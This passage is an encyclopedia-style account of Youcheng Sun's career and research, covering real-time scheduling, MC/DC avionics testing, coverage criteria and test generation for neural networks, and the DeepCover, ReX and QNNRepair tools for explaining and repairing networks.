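# Youcheng Sun: career and research on testing and verifying AI software

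## Education, academic posts and early work on safety-critical software

Youcheng Sun is a computer scientist who develops methods for testing and verifying software, especially software that contains neural networks or language models. He is an assistant professor of computer science at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi. In much of his research, he takes a technique that engineers already use on aircraft or car software and adapts it to trained models.

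Sun earned his first degree in computer science at Jilin University in China and a master's (110 cum laude) at the University of Trento in Italy. He received his doctorate in computer engineering from the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna in Pisa, according to his MBZUAI staff profile, *Youcheng Sun*. He then worked as a postdoctoral researcher at Oxford until 31 May 2019, according to the University of Oxford's *Youcheng Sun*, before holding faculty posts at Queen's University Belfast and the University of Manchester. He was still an assistant professor at Manchester in March 2024, when he gave the talk announced in MBZUAI's *Trustworthiness Assurance for Autonomous Software Systems in the AI Era* (2024). He has since left Manchester, and his main post is now at MBZUAI.

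His funders include the Ethereum Foundation, BAE Systems, the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) and Google, which gave him an ASPIRE research award in 2022. The Alan Turing Institute has supported him through a visiting programme for researchers in the UK and Italy. He is an associate editor of *ACM Transactions on Software Engineering and Methodology* (TOSEM), a leading journal in the field, and guest editor of its special issue on software engineering and AI.

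### Real-time scheduling

Sun began by studying whether programs that share a processor will meet their deadlines, a problem unrelated to machine learning. In a car's engine controller, for example, one processor runs many small programs, or tasks, each of which starts again at regular intervals and has to finish by a deadline. Under fixed-priority scheduling, the processor always runs the most important waiting task, interrupting a less important one if necessary. The designer needs to know whether every run of every task will finish in time, whatever order the tasks start in. dblp's bibliography page *Youcheng Sun* lists ten journal and conference papers from 2013 to 2016. Giuseppe Lipari co-wrote nine of them, and nearly all concern this question or closely related ones.

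One way to answer it is to model the system as a timed automaton, a finite set of states together with clocks that measure the time between events. *A Generic Approach to Schedulability Analysis of Real-Time Systems*, a doctoral thesis from Uppsala, describes this method. Each state has a task, a transition into the state represents the event that triggers the task, and a constraint on the clocks determines when the event may occur. The designer can then add a state for a missed deadline and have a program search for any sequence of events that leads to it. If no such sequence exists, the system is safe. This is an example of formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program or model satisfies a stated property for all inputs in a given range.

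Sun and Lipari worked with a richer model, the linear hybrid automaton, in which a variable can also stop or run at a different rate. This suits scheduling because the variable that tracks the work done on a task must stop while another task interrupts it. The earliest of the papers, *Parametric Schedulability Analysis of Fixed Priority Real-Time Distributed Systems* (Sun, Soulat and colleagues, 2013), addresses the parametric form of the problem, in which the designer leaves some timings open and asks which values keep the system within its deadlines.

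All of this treats every deadline as hard, meaning that a single miss counts as failure. In many control systems, however, the controller can usually absorb one late update, though a run of them may make the machine unstable. *Weakly hard Real-Time Systems*, a report from the University of York, introduced the term "weakly hard" for systems that can tolerate "a clearly specified degree of missed deadlines". The guarantee is usually that a task misses at most m deadlines in any K consecutive runs, for example at most one in any five. This is much stronger than an average miss rate of 20%, which would allow a hundred misses in a row if another four hundred runs were on time.

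Sun and Di Natale (2017), in *Weakly hard schedulability analysis for fixed priority scheduling of periodic real-time tasks*, gave a method for proving such guarantees when nobody knows the tasks' relative starting times. The difficulty shows up in an example with three tasks, listed from highest to lowest priority:

| Task | Running time | Deadline after start | Starts every |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
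| 2 | 3 | 5 | 15 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 6 |

Suppose all three tasks start together at time 0. Task 3 has to wait and finishes its first run at time 8, missing its deadline of 6. Its next two runs are on time. On a single processor, a simultaneous start is the worst case for how long any one run takes, so in ordinary hard analysis the designer could stop here. But it is not the worst case for the number of misses. If task 2 starts half a time unit before the other two, task 3's first run is late again. Its third run still has half a unit of work left when task 2 starts again at time 15, and it is late too, so task 3 misses two deadlines in three runs.

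There are too many possible sets of starting times to try them all, so Sun and Di Natale wrote the problem as a mixed integer linear program, which is a list of linear inequalities over unknowns, some of which must be whole numbers. The unknowns include the tasks' starting times, the finishing time of each run, and a marker for each run that equals 1 if the run is late. Sun and Di Natale then required the markers to sum to at least m + 1. If a solver proves that no solution exists, the task can never miss more than m deadlines in K runs. To save computing time, they let some counts of interruptions take fractional values, which admits a few schedules that could never happen. The solver may therefore find a solution even when the task can never miss more than m deadlines, but a proof that no solution exists is still valid.

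Sun and Di Natale tried their analysis on a fuel-injection application with about 1,000 functions spread over 15 tasks. One task could not be guaranteed to meet every deadline, because a lower-priority task could block it. They proved that it would miss at most two deadlines in any five runs, three in any ten and four in any fifteen. They also generated thousands of artificial systems and examined the lowest-priority task in each, discarding the systems where that task met every deadline. At 85% processor load, the task was guaranteed to miss at most one deadline in any five runs in between 43% and 54% of the remaining systems, depending on the number of tasks. More than 90% had a guarantee of at most two misses in five. Many designs that a hard analysis rejects therefore still have a usable guarantee, but the benefit shrinks quickly as load rises. With ten tasks, 90.8% of systems met a limit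 of two misses in ten at 80% load, compared with 6.8% at 95%.

The method is also limited in how many tasks it can handle. With 50 tasks, 41.9% of the one-in-five checks ran past a 30-minute limit. A reviewer, whose comments are attached to the manuscript in Sant'Anna's archive, objected that the analysis ignores the scheduler's own running time and relies on worst-case execution times that engineers may be unable to estimate. Sun and Di Natale replied that most papers in the field also leave out the overhead, which is true but does not resolve the practical concern. Sun, Di Natale and Paolo Pazzaglia generalised the analysis in 2021, and *Global Scheduling of Weakly-Hard Real-Time Tasks using Job-Level Priority Classes* (2024) extends weakly hard scheduling to multicore processors.

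### Test coverage and MC/DC

A proof about a program's timing does not show that the program computes the right result. Industry relies mainly on testing to check that, and testers have to decide when to stop. One way to decide is to measure test coverage, which is the share of a defined set of test conditions that the tests satisfy. The simplest version is the fraction of the program's statements that the tests have executed.

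For the most critical avionics software, the guidance asks for something more demanding, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). A decision is a true-or-false expression on which the program's behaviour depends, and its conditions are the elementary comparisons inside it. MC/DC requires tests to show that each condition can by itself change the outcome of the decision. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate it with the decision ((a > 3) or (b = 0)) and (c ≠ 4), for which four tests are enough:

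| Test | a > 3 | b = 0 | c ≠ 4 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | false | true | false | false |
| 2 | true | false | true | true |
| 3 | false | false | true | false |
| 4 | false | true | true | true |

Tests 2 and 3 differ only in whether a > 3, and the outcome flips, so a > 3 independently affects the decision. Tests 3 and 4 show the same for b = 0, and tests 1 and 4 for c ≠ 4.

Tests 1 and 2 alone make every condition, and the decision itself, true once and false once. But all three conditions change between them, so if a programmer had mistakenly left out the comparison b = 0, both tests would still give the expected result. Test 4 exposes the omission. Testing every combination would take eight tests here and over a thousand for ten conditions, while MC/DC often needs only one more test than there are conditions.

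### Generating avionics tests from requirements

Sun led the source-code testing and verification in two British airborne-software projects, SECT-AIR and AUTOSAC (Automated Testing of SPARK Ada Contracts), and was a member of SAFURE, a European project on safety and security in systems that mix critical and less critical functions. *Functional Requirements-Based Automated Testing for Avionics* (Sun, Brain and colleagues, 2017), which came out of AUTOSAC, is the most detailed published account of this work. The paper, a collaboration between Oxford, Altran, Rolls-Royce and Rapita Systems, addresses the expensive task of producing the tests called for in DO-178C, the guidance for airborne software. Engineers derive these tests from the requirements, without looking at the code, and only afterwards measure how much of the code the tests exercise.

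The authors estimate that writing, debugging and reviewing such tests takes two days per function. They put the total at 50 person-years for a project of 250,000 lines, with 25 lines per function. But their figures give 20,000 working days, which is closer to 90 person-years.

Their method starts from requirements written in a formal language as preconditions (what must hold before a function runs) and postconditions (what must hold after it). A tool uses these to derive the situations that a good set of tests should include. For the requirement that M ≥ 0 and N ≤ 1000, MC/DC yields three situations: both conditions true, only the first false, and only the second false. Programmers often make mistakes at the edge of a range, so the method then splits each "at least" and "at most" into the boundary value and the rest of the allowed range. M = 0 and M > 0 become separate cases, for example,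 which brings the total from three situations to eight once N is split the same way.

The team used bounded model checking to find concrete inputs. This technique searches all executions of a program up to a fixed length for one that violates a property. For each situation they wanted to test, they gave the tool CBMC the claim that the situation never occurs. If the claim was false, CBMC returned a counterexample, a concrete execution in which the situation occurs, and the values in it became the test. If the claim was true, the requirements ruled the situation out and no test was needed.

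In one of their examples, a function adds two numbers and caps the result at 10. The criterion produces nine situations for the postcondition, six of which describe a wrong answer, such as a result larger than the sum when the sum is below 10. CBMC discards those six and finds inputs for the other three. It lets the output take any value the postcondition permits and never reads the function's body, so the tests stay as independent of the code as hand-written ones.

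Rolls-Royce supplied two components written in Ada for the trial, one for health monitoring and one for a temperature sensor. Engineers first had to add the formal requirements to the existing code. The generated tests executed every statement in ten of the eleven subprograms and 68.75% of the statements in the other. Sun and colleagues traced such gaps to requirements that needed refining and to the toolchain's translation step. CBMC could not read Ada, so the team converted the requirements into C, which has no simple equivalent for some Ada features.

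These results are good for a prototype, but statement coverage is a fairly easy measure, weaker than the MC/DC that the guidance requires for function bodies. The paper doesn't report how many faults the tests would catch or how many hours they saved. Its claim of a significant reduction in human effort rests on the estimate of what manual testing costs, and the time spent writing formal requirements would reduce any saving. Rolls-Royce considered the toolchain one of its candidates for cutting verification costs.

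### From programs to neural networks

Sun turned to neural networks while he was at Oxford. A neural network is a function built from layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the values from the previous layer by numerical weights set in training, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through an activation function. The most common activation function is ReLU, which leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative values into zero. In a small network from *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, the input (0, 1) gives the three neurons of the first hidden layer the sums 1, −2 and 1. ReLU turns these into 1, 0 and 1, so the second neuron is inactive for this input. In a classifier, the output neuron with the largest value determines the label.

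Ordinary code coverage is of little use for testing neural networks. The program that runs a network performs much the same multiplications and additions for every input, so a few tests can execute all of its statements while leaving the weights, which hold what the network has learned, almost unexamined. Networks can also fail without any faulty line of code. In an adversarial example, a very slight change to a correctly classified input makes the network classify it differently. Sun and colleagues, including researchers from Liverpool and Dstl, therefore adapted MC/DC to neurons, treating a change in a neuron's sign like a condition changing from true to false.

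## Coverage criteria for neural networks

The first coverage measure for neural networks was neuron coverage, the share of hidden neurons that at least one test activates. Kexin Pei and colleagues introduced it in 2017 with the testing tool DeepXplore. It resembles statement coverage in ordinary code and is about as easy to satisfy, since a few training images can be enough to activate every neuron. Testing every combination of active and inactive neurons would be much stricter, but a network with n hidden neurons has up to 2ⁿ combinations. Sun and colleagues modelled criteria of intermediate strictness on modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC).

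Sun's main collaborators in this work were Xiaowei Huang at Liverpool, and Daniel Kroening and Marta Kwiatkowska at Oxford. Huang and Kwiatkowska had published a method in 2017 for verifying networks by exhaustive search, layer by layer. The number of cases grows too quickly for this method to handle large networks, so testing was an attractive alternative.

### Conditions, decisions and signs

Sun and colleagues treat each neuron as a decision and the neurons in the previous layer as its conditions. In large networks, a decision or condition can be a group of neurons instead of a single one.

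A neuron's value can change by any amount, so the criteria define which changes count. A neuron's sign is +1 if its sum is zero or more and −1 otherwise, so a sign change means the neuron switches between active and inactive. A value change is a change in the neuron's value that the tester considers significant, such as a doubling.

Their closest analogue of MC/DC is sign-sign (SS) coverage. Take neuron i in layer k, neuron j in layer k + 1, and two inputs x₁ and x₂. The two inputs SS-cover the pair (i, j) if:

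- sign(i, x₁) ≠ sign(i, x₂);
- sign(h, x₁) = sign(h, x₂) for every other neuron h in layer k;
- sign(j, x₁) ≠ sign(j, x₂).

The SS coverage of a test set is the fraction of the network's pairs that it covers. A layer of 67 neurons followed by one of 22 alone gives 1,474 pairs.

Sun and colleagues illustrate the definition on their small example network with the inputs (0.1, 0) and (0, −1):

| Neuron | Sum for (0.1, 0) | Sum for (0, −1) | Sign change |
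|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer, neuron 1 | 0.4 | −1 | yes |
| First hidden layer, neuron 2 | 0 | 2 | no |
| First hidden layer, neuron 3 | −0.1 | −1 | no |
| Second hidden layer, neuron 1 | 0.8 | −14 | yes |

Only neuron 1 changes sign in the first hidden layer, and neuron 1 in the second layer changes sign too, so the inputs cover this pair.

However, a different neuron causes the flip. Neuron 2 in the first layer goes from 0 to 2, and its connection to the decision neuron has a weight of −7, which accounts for the whole −14. If only neuron 1 had switched off, the decision neuron's sum would have fallen from 0.8 to 0, which still counts as positive. SS coverage is weaker evidence of an independent effect than the analogy with MC/DC suggests, because a neuron can keep its sign while its value changes a great deal, whereas a condition in MC/DC that keeps its truth value hasn't changed.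 Choosing two inputs that are close together reduces the problem, but the definition doesn't require it.

A decision neuron can also flip when no neuron in the previous layer does, and a large jump in its value may matter even if its sign stays the same. Sun and colleagues added three more criteria for these cases:

| Criterion | Change in the condition neuron | Change in the decision neuron | Example |
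|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-sign (SS) | Sign; others in its layer keep theirs | Sign | (0.1, 0) and (0, −1) |
| Value-sign (VS) | Value; no sign in its layer changes | Sign | (0, 1) and (0.1, 0.1) |
| Sign-value (SV) | Sign; others in its layer keep theirs | Value, with the same sign | (0, −1) and (0.1, −0.1) |
| Value-value (VV) | Value; no sign in its layer changes | Value, with the same sign | (0, 1) and (0.1, 0.5) |

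In the VS example, a neuron in the second hidden layer drops from 8 to −0.5 even though every neuron in the first layer keeps its sign. In their experiments, Sun and colleagues required the decision neuron's value to grow at least twofold for SV and fivefold for VV. They set no threshold for the condition neuron's value and acknowledge that these choices are experimental.

Full SS coverage guarantees full neuron coverage, because each neuron in a covered pair changes sign between the two tests and so must be active in one of them. Full neuron coverage does not guarantee full SS coverage, so SS coverage is the stricter criterion. Only experiments can show whether stricter coverage leads to tests that find more faults.

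### Generating the tests

Random inputs rarely satisfy these conditions, so Sun and colleagues construct inputs that do. Their first method uses the fact that, once an input fixes which neurons in a ReLU network are active, ReLU acts linearly on each neuron. The network, although non-linear as a whole, can then be written as a list of linear equations and inequalities.

To cover a pair, the program runs an image x₁ through the network and records the neurons' signs. It reverses the signs of the two chosen neurons, keeps the signs of all the others in the condition's layer and in earlier layers, and passes the resulting constraints to a linear-programming solver. The solver looks for an input x₂ that produces the new pattern while minimising the largest change to any pixel. Each call took less than a second on a laptop for the networks that were timed. If the solver finds nothing, the pair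 may still be coverable from another image or with different signs in the earlier layers.

This becomes too slow for networks with millions of neurons, so the second method uses gradients, which show how a small change to each pixel would affect the output. The search starts with a perturbed copy of x₁. If neurons that should have kept their signs have changed sign, it moves the copy back towards x₁. Otherwise, it moves the copy further away. It stops after a limited number of steps and may not succeed.

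Nobody has labelled the new images, so the testers also need a rule for recognising a failure. Sun and colleagues count only adversarial examples as failures, so their experiments provide little evidence about other kinds of error.

They first tried the solver on ten small networks trained to read handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Each network had three to five hidden layers and an accuracy of at least 97%. SS coverage ranged from 86.7% to 100%, and between 5.8% and 18.9% of the test pairs contained an adversarial example. The three lowest coverage figures came from networks with five hidden layers, and pairs deeper in a network were generally harder to cover. SV coverage was almost always complete, but its test pairs were the least likely to contain an adversarial example, at 2.4% to 6.7%.

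Testing every pair takes a lot of computation, so they also tried keeping only the ten strongest incoming connections of each decision neuron. Coverage and yield were similar to those of the full criterion.

They ran a larger trial on VGG16, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs. They sampled 2,000 pairs in which the condition was an arbitrary group of neurons. When groups contained up to 0.1% of a layer's neurons, 10.5% of the resulting tests were adversarial. This share rose to 13.6% with a limit of 0.5%, and to 14.6% with a limit of 1%. In one adversarial test, the network labelled a traffic light as lipstick. Smaller groups led to subtler adversarial examples, though a typical one still altered about half of the pixels slightly.

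These trials show that a program can reach high SS coverage and find adversarial examples along the way, but not that coverage helped to find them. Any search for slightly altered images is likely to turn up some adversarial examples, so the natural comparison would have been a search of the same size that ignored coverage.

### DeepConcolic

*Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2018) presents DeepConcolic, a tool that supports several coverage criteria. Concolic testing alternates between running concrete inputs and solving symbolic constraints to find new ones. Engineers already used it on ordinary programs, where running inputs is fast but tends to miss rare paths, while symbolic analysis can reach those paths but is too slow to apply to all of them.

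The user gives DeepConcolic a network, a starting input and a list of requirements, such as "some test activates this neuron". It then works as follows:

1. It removes every requirement that the current tests already satisfy.
2. It runs the tests and looks for the requirement that is closest to being satisfied. For neuron coverage, this means the inactive neuron whose sum is nearest to becoming positive, after adjusting for the typical size of values in each layer. For SS coverage, it means the condition neuron whose sum is closest to zero.
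3. It solves for a new input that meets the requirement, starting from the most promising test.
4. It keeps the new input if it is close enough to a correctly labelled image. Otherwise it tries again, and gives up on the requirement when the computing budget runs out.
5. Once no requirement is left to try, it checks the test set for adversarial examples.

Because steps 4 and 5 are separate, a tester can replace the rule for recognising failures without rewriting the search, which aims for coverage rather than wrong labels.

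On an MNIST network, DeepConcolic reached 97.60% neuron coverage, compared with 80.77% to 82.68% for DeepXplore in its three modes. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, DeepConcolic reached 84.98% when it limited the largest change to any pixel and 98.63% when it limited the number of pixels changed, while DeepXplore reached 77.56% to 83.25%. But DeepXplore finished in seconds, while the DeepConcolic experiments had a 12-hour limit, so a tester with limited time might prefer to run DeepXplore many times.

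DeepConcolic can also test how sharply a network's output responds to changes in its input. The Lipschitz constant measures this as an upper limit on the change in output divided by the change in input. For one MNIST image, a million random pairs of nearby inputs produced ratios of at most 3.23, whereas DeepConcolic found a pair with a ratio of 10.38. This result shows the value of directed search more clearly than the coverage figures do, because a high ratio is itself a sign of vulnerability.

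The yields of adversarial examples were much less favourable to SS coverage:

| Criterion | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 13.93% | 0.79% |
| SS coverage | 0.02% | 0.36% |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 0.20% | 7.71% |

Neuron boundary coverage requires tests that push neuron values outside a given range. These figures are for the version that limits how much any pixel can change.

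The 0.02% is far below the 5.8% to 18.9% that Sun and colleagues reported for SS coverage on MNIST, but the two experiments had different set-ups. The earlier one worked through neuron pairs in ten fully connected networks, measured the share of adversarial examples among test pairs, and set no fixed limit on how far an adversarial example could be from the original. For SS coverage, DeepConcolic started with 1,000 images, chose its targets differently, tested only a subset of the neurons, and counted an adversarial example only if no pixel had changed by more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

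Even within DeepConcolic, the comparison is uneven because neuron coverage started from a single image. Still, the stricter criterion had a lower yield than neuron coverage on both datasets. The ranking of the criteria also changed with the dataset and the distance measure, so Sun and colleagues recommend examining coverage criteria under several measures.

### Does higher coverage mean better testing?

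Coverage is a useful measure of testing only if test sets with higher coverage are better at exposing faults. Early studies supported this link by adding adversarial examples to a test set and finding that coverage rose. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, pointed out that coverage rises when a test set gets bigger, whatever the new tests are. They started with 5,000 CIFAR-10 images that covered 58.53% of the ranges of neuron values seen in training. Adding 5,000 adversarial images raised coverage to 63.83%, but adding 5,000 ordinary images instead raised it to 64.50%.

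They therefore compared test sets of equal size. For nine combinations of dataset and network, they built hundreds of sets that mixed ordinary and adversarial inputs in random proportions, and calculated the rank correlation between coverage and the share of adversarial inputs. Five measures based on individual neurons mostly had weak, insignificant or negative correlations.

SS coverage required too much computation for the full study, so Chen and colleagues ran a smaller experiment with 200 sets of 1,000 inputs, using a VGG-16 network trained on CIFAR-10. Sets with more adversarial inputs tended to have lower SS coverage (correlation −0.54). This is serious evidence against using SS coverage to grade a test set, though it comes from one network and one attack method. It is weaker evidence against using SS coverage to generate tests, because Sun's programs build the second input of each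 pair to change one sign in a layer, while a random collection of images will contain few such pairs.

In *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) studied the networks rather than the test sets. They trained 25 networks, attacked each one in three ways, and retrained it on the resulting adversarial examples, for a total of 100 networks. Neuron coverage had a weak negative correlation with one standard estimate of robustness and no significant correlation with another. Increases in coverage from the added tests also did not correlate with increases in robustness after retraining.

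The first comparison used the same test images for every network, so it shows whether networks with high coverage are robust, not whether high-coverage tests find faults. The retraining result is more relevant to practice because developers usually repair a network by retraining it. Dong and colleagues did not measure the MC/DC-style criteria. They suggest, as one possible explanation for their results, that existing criteria are too weak, and they cite Sun's finding that a few tests can achieve high neuron coverage.

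Coverage has also done poorly as a guide for generating tests. In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) repeated an earlier comparison on four datasets and nine networks, and confirmed that methods that follow the gradient directly uncover more failures than methods driven by coverage. Retraining on tests that had increased coverage was also no better than retraining on tests that hadn't. This study, too, left out SS coverage and its relatives, but it made the comparison missing from Sun's 2018 experiments.

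Sun returned to coverage criteria in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022), written with researchers including Corina Păsăreanu of NASA Ames. Their tool, DNNCov, measures how well a given test set meets neuron coverage, its extensions and all four MC/DC-style criteria. It also counts how many tests satisfy each condition, because two test sets with the same coverage percentage can differ greatly in how evenly they exercise a network.

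On the standard test sets for five networks, SS coverage ranged from 5.77% to 44.17%, while neuron coverage with a threshold of zero ranged from 67.65% to 100%. SS coverage is hard to satisfy with tests that weren't built for it, as its designers intended.

Usman and colleagues then checked whether the measures vary with differences between test sets that matter to a tester. They made sets of 800 digit images, with each set containing between one and ten different digits. Eleven of the fourteen measures were highest for the set with all ten digits, but SS coverage was 0% for every set, so it could not be used to compare them. It also stayed at 0% when they added images with a hidden trigger, a white square that made a deliberately corrupted network output "7".

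SS coverage did rise when Usman and colleagues replaced up to 10% of a clean set with adversarial images, the opposite of what Chen and colleagues had found. The attacks may explain the difference. Usman and colleagues used a quick method that can change pixels a lot, while Chen and colleagues used one that looks for the smallest change that fools the network. Usman and colleagues conclude that many existing structural measures are insensitive to the diversity of a test set and to its ability to reveal defects. As a co-author, Sun thus agreed with much of the critics' case, although he and his colleagues planned to develop better structural measures.

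Other researchers have continued to propose new criteria, such as Neural Coverage (NLC), which measures how widely the outputs of neurons vary and how they vary together. In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) object that NLC's value can fall when a tester adds tests. If two tests give a neuron the values 10 and −10, the variance is 100, but adding tests with the values 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. NLC's designers proposed ignoring any test that lowers the score. The result then depends on the order of the tests, and Kim and colleagues observed differences of up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so testers cannot use it to decide when to stop.

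Sun's four criteria avoid all of these problems. Adding a test never makes a covered pair uncovered, the order of the tests makes no difference, and the result is a percentage. The criteria therefore have the formal properties of a coverage criterion, but the evidence on whether they measure the quality of testing is thin and partly negative. Testers also cannot assume that 100% coverage is attainable, since there may be some pairs that no two inputs can cover.

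### Selecting tests by robustness

Sun has largely set structural coverage aside in his later work on choosing tests. In 2021 he worked on *RobOT* with Jingyi Wang and Jun Sun, who had both co-authored Dong's critical study. RobOT starts from the finding that neuron coverage does not track robustness, and scores tests by how useful they are for retraining. The score uses the gradient to estimate how much further a small change to the input could increase the network's error. Testers can use the score to choose inputs for retraining and to judge whether further testing is still improving the network.

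*FAST*, which Sun published in 2024 with a team that again included Wang and Kwiatkowska, presents a method for choosing which test inputs to label first. Testers often have many unlabelled inputs but can label only some of them, so they begin with those on which the network is least certain. This misses inputs on which the network is confident but wrong. FAST identifies internal features that add noise to the network's confidence, removes their influence, and recalculates the uncertainty before ranking the inputs.

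Both methods tell a developer which inputs deserve attention, but neither sets a fixed list of test conditions as MC/DC does.

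## Explaining, repairing and identifying neural networks

Sun thinks a trustworthy neural network needs more than coverage-guided testing. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018), a review of 202 papers that he wrote with seven co-authors, defines trustworthiness as "Certification + Explanation", an idea taken from the car and aircraft industries. In certification, a manufacturer shows an authority that a product behaves correctly before it goes into use. This takes both testing and verification, and when the survey appeared, verification was still limited to small networks or approximate answers. Explanation comes later, whenever someone needs to know why the product did something unexpected.

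In the abstract for his March 2024 talk at MBZUAI, Sun again presents formal verification, software testing and explainable AI as complementary ways to build trust. He links the need for them to public concern about safety after "high-profile and sometimes fatal incidents involving autonomous systems", and says all three can help with copyright protection for AI models.

### Explaining an image classifier

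Sun's methods for explaining and repairing networks both start from fault localisation, a debugging technique that ranks parts of a program by how strongly their execution is associated with failing tests. A statement that runs in most of the failing tests and few of the passing ones is a good place to look for the bug. Sun had already published on fault localisation for ordinary programs when he began working with Hana Chockler of King's College London, who studies causality. In *Explaining Image Classifiers using Statistical Fault Localization* (2019), Sun, Chockler and colleagues used the technique to find which pixels lead a network to label an image as it does.

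They define an explanation as a minimal set of pixels that is enough for the network to give the same label when all the other pixels are masked, meaning set to a background colour. The label can be right or wrong. Their tool, DeepCover, needs to see only the network's labels, and works as follows:

1. It makes 2,000 copies of the image, masking a random set of pixels in each. If a copy loses the original label, the next copy has fewer masked pixels. If the label survives, the next copy has more. This keeps the two outcomes roughly balanced.
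2. It scores each pixel by how closely masking it goes together with losing the label.
3. It starts again from a fully masked image and reveals pixels in order of score, highest first, until the original label returns. The revealed pixels are the explanation.

DeepCover can score pixels with any of four formulas from software debugging. One of them, Ochiai, takes the number of copies in which the pixel is masked and the label is lost, and divides it by √(L × M), where L is the number of copies that lost the label and M is the number in which the pixel is masked.

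Here is an invented example with four parts of a cat picture in place of thousands of pixels. Of ten masked copies, five lose the label "cat":

| Part | Masked, label lost | Masked, label kept | Ochiai score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye | 4 | 0 | 4/√(5 × 4) = 0.89 |
| Ear | 3 | 2 | 3/√(5 × 5) = 0.60 |
| Grass | 2 | 2 | 2/√(5 × 4) = 0.45 |
| Sky | 1 | 3 | 1/√(5 × 4) = 0.22 |

DeepCover would reveal the eye first. If the network still didn't answer "cat", it would add the ear, and if the label then returned, the explanation would be the eye and the ear. (The example treats masking a pixel as the equivalent of executing a statement. The paper's printed definitions have this the other way round, which would put the most important pixels last.)

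The result is always sufficient, because DeepCover stops only when the label returns. It may not be minimal, since a pixel revealed early can become unnecessary once others are revealed. Finding an exact explanation is intractable because an image of 224 × 224 pixels has 2⁵⁰¹⁷⁶ subsets of pixels.

Sun and his co-authors compared DeepCover with five other tools on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. DeepCover explained nearly 40% of the labels with at most a tenth of the pixels, about twice the share for Extremal, the next best tool. But a small explanation isn't necessarily a good one, and Sun and his colleagues cite evidence that people prefer some redundancy.

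They therefore also built a test with a known answer. They pasted part of a red panda into 1,000 unrelated pictures, kept the combinations the network labelled "red panda", and checked whether each tool's top-ranked pixels matched the pasted area. The score was the area shared by the two regions divided by the area they cover together. DeepCover scored at least 0.5 on 76.7% of the images, compared with 70.7% for Extremal and 55.8% for a tool called RISE. At a stricter threshold of 0.7, RISE did best, with 25.7% of the images compared with DeepCover's 9.8%. DeepCover therefore finds the right area more often than RISE but outlines it less exactly.

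Explanations can also expose a network that gets the right answer for a bad reason. One network correctly labelled a picture "cowboy hat", but DeepCover's explanation consisted of the wearer's face. In another experiment, the team used a face-recognition network that an attacker had trained to misbehave whenever a small square appeared in the image. At the 0.5 threshold, the top 8% of pixels located the square in 80% of cases.

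### From correlation to causes

DeepCover masks pixels at random, treats them as separate items, and scores them by correlation. Chockler, Kroening and Sun (2021), in *Compositional Explanations for Image Classifiers*, judged the resulting ranking "much less precise" than one based on causes. They were particularly interested in partly hidden objects, such as a bus with a person standing in front of it, where the pixels that matter lie in separate places. Existing tools did poorly on such images, and the usual benchmarks contained few of them.

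The new method gives each part of an image a degree of responsibility for the label. In the 2021 version, this is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other parts that must be masked before masking this one changes the label. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2024; published in a journal in June 2026) bases the definition on sufficiency instead. A part's responsibility is 1 divided by the number of parts in the smallest explanation that contains it. If the network needs both left-hand quarters of an image and nothing else, each has a responsibility of 1/2.

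Their tool, ReX, cuts the image into four rectangles at random and tries every combination of masked and visible rectangles. It then divides the rectangles that matter in the same way, until the pieces contain fewer than ten pixels or all four have the same responsibility. When two rectangles are needed together, ReX keeps one visible while it divides the other. Because an unlucky first cut can hide the pattern, ReX repeats the search from 20 random starting cuts and averages the results. The last step, revealing pixels in order until the label returns, is the same as in DeepCover.

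This search relies on important pixels lying near other important pixels. Chockler and her co-authors say this could fail in principle, especially on adversarial images, but they haven't seen it fail in practice.

They compared ReX with eight other tools on four datasets. On ImageNet photographs and a standard network, ResNet50, ReX's explanations covered 3.3% of the image on average, compared with 4.9% for Grad-CAM, which has access to the network's internals, and 6.5% for LIME, which doesn't. On images partly covered by an artificial patch, 97% of ReX's explanation lay outside the patch, compared with 85% to 92% for the others. ReX took about six seconds per image, two seconds longer than Grad-CAM.

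ReX's results are more mixed than Chockler and colleagues suggest. They describe it as better on every standard measure except one that they reject. One of those measures tracks how fast the network's confidence rises as pixels are revealed in order of rank. LIME beat ReX on this measure for all four datasets when the network was a vision transformer, a newer type. The size comparison also favours ReX, because the other tools were not designed to find minimal sufficient sets. DeepCover was not among the eight tools compared, so the comparison doesn't show how much the causal ranking improved on the original.

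A more basic worry about both tools is that a photograph reduced to a few patches looks nothing like the images the network was trained on. In *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) accept that this applies to virtually every masked image ReX makes. They reply that its explanations nearly always fall inside or overlap the area that people have marked as the object. But overlap is a loose standard. On one dataset in the 2024 comparison, only 64% of the average ReX explanation for ResNet50 lay inside the marked area.

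### Repairing a compressed network

The same ranking idea works on neurons. To run a network on a small device, engineers often quantise it, storing its weights as 8-bit integers instead of more precise numbers. This saves memory and time but can reduce accuracy. In *QNNRepair*, a Manchester project, Song, Sun, Lucas Cordeiro and colleagues (2023) look for the neurons responsible for the lost accuracy and adjust their weights.

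QNNRepair treats an image as a passing test if the original and quantised networks give it the same label, and as a failing test if they don't. For each image, it records which neurons are active in one network and inactive in the other, and treats these neurons like executed statements in a program. A neuron whose activation differs mostly on failing tests gets a high score under any of seven fault-localisation formulas.

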